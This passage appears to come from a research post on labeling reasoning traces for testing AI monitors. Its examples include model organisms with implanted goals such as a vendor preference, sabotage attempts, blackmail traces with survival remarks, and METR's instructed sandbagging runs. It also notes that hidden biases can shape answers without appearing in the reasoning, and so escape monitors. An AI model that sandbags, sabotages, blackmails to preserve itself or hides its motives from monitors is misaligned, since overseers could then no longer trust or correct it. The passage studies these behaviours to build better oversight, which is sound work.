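This reply works only where the comparison rates are close to zero. It doesn't help with trace B, and a developer who keeps only prompts like trace A's reintroduces the selection bias. The objection is correct about most prompts with middling rates, but it isn't a good reason to reject the label on trace A.

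A related complaint is that these tests measure how openly a model reports an influence on its answer, not whether a monitor would catch misbehaviour. This is fair for tests that use planted hints, because following a professor's suggestion is not really misconduct. It applies less to a model organism trained towards something harmful, because the influence being tested is then what the monitor is supposed to find.

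### Labels from outputs and from reading

*OwlSight* rules out labels from the final output where one outcome can have several causes. Its example is sycophancy, where a model that repeats a user's wrong answer may be deferring to the user or may not know the right answer. Careful experiments have to separate the two before the output can serve as a label. The choice of Norvane can also have several causes, so labeling each run by what it contains, without counterfactuals, is unreliable.

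*OwlSight* labels those cases by reading the trace. It counts concrete steps towards sabotage, even if the attempt fails, but not a mere mention of the behaviour. This works far better for trace C than an output label, which would be negative because the organism chose a rival.

Someone who labels traces by reading them will miss some cases where the goal was active, and the monitor is likely to miss the same ones. The clinical organisms with an age bias, for example, seldom used it openly in their reasoning. Where the bias affected the answer without appearing in the trace, a reader would write "negative", a monitor would agree, and the test would count the monitor as correct. A reader can also give too much weight to stated motives. The remarks about survival in the blackmail traces hardly affected what the model did.

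METR found no natural cases of sandbagging beyond models giving up early, so it told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to underperform in various ways. An instruction is stronger evidence of what a model was attempting than the model's output is, but the model may not follow it. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen models followed the same kind of instruction far less often. METR therefore reviewed every positive run by hand, and it warns that a model's behaviour can fit some of the labels for benign reasons.

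In the instructed runs, the model also often mentioned the instruction, which marked those runs as positives. METR had another model edit such lines, for example changing "I'm supposed to sabotage this task" to "I want to sabotage this task". It put all the reasoning traces through the same procedure so that the editing wouldn't identify the positives. The editing makes the dataset better for testing monitors but worse for resampling, because an edited prefix is no longer text that the original model wrote.

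METR's results also suggest that output labels are adequate for cheating, which usually shows up in the code. Access to the reasoning made little difference to catching it, but was key to catching sandbagging, which often isn't visible in the output. An implanted preference for one vendor is closer to sandbagging, since the order form looks the same whatever the reason for choosing that vendor.

A reader can label a whole dataset quickly, and the counterfactual checks can measure how often the labels are wrong. Suppose the developer collects 200 Norvane traces from prompts with the same check results as trace A's, and the reader labels them without seeing those results. At least 83% of such choices depend on the goal training, so no more than 34 of the 200 should be independent of it. If the reader marks 60 as negative, the reader has missed the goal in at least 26 of them.
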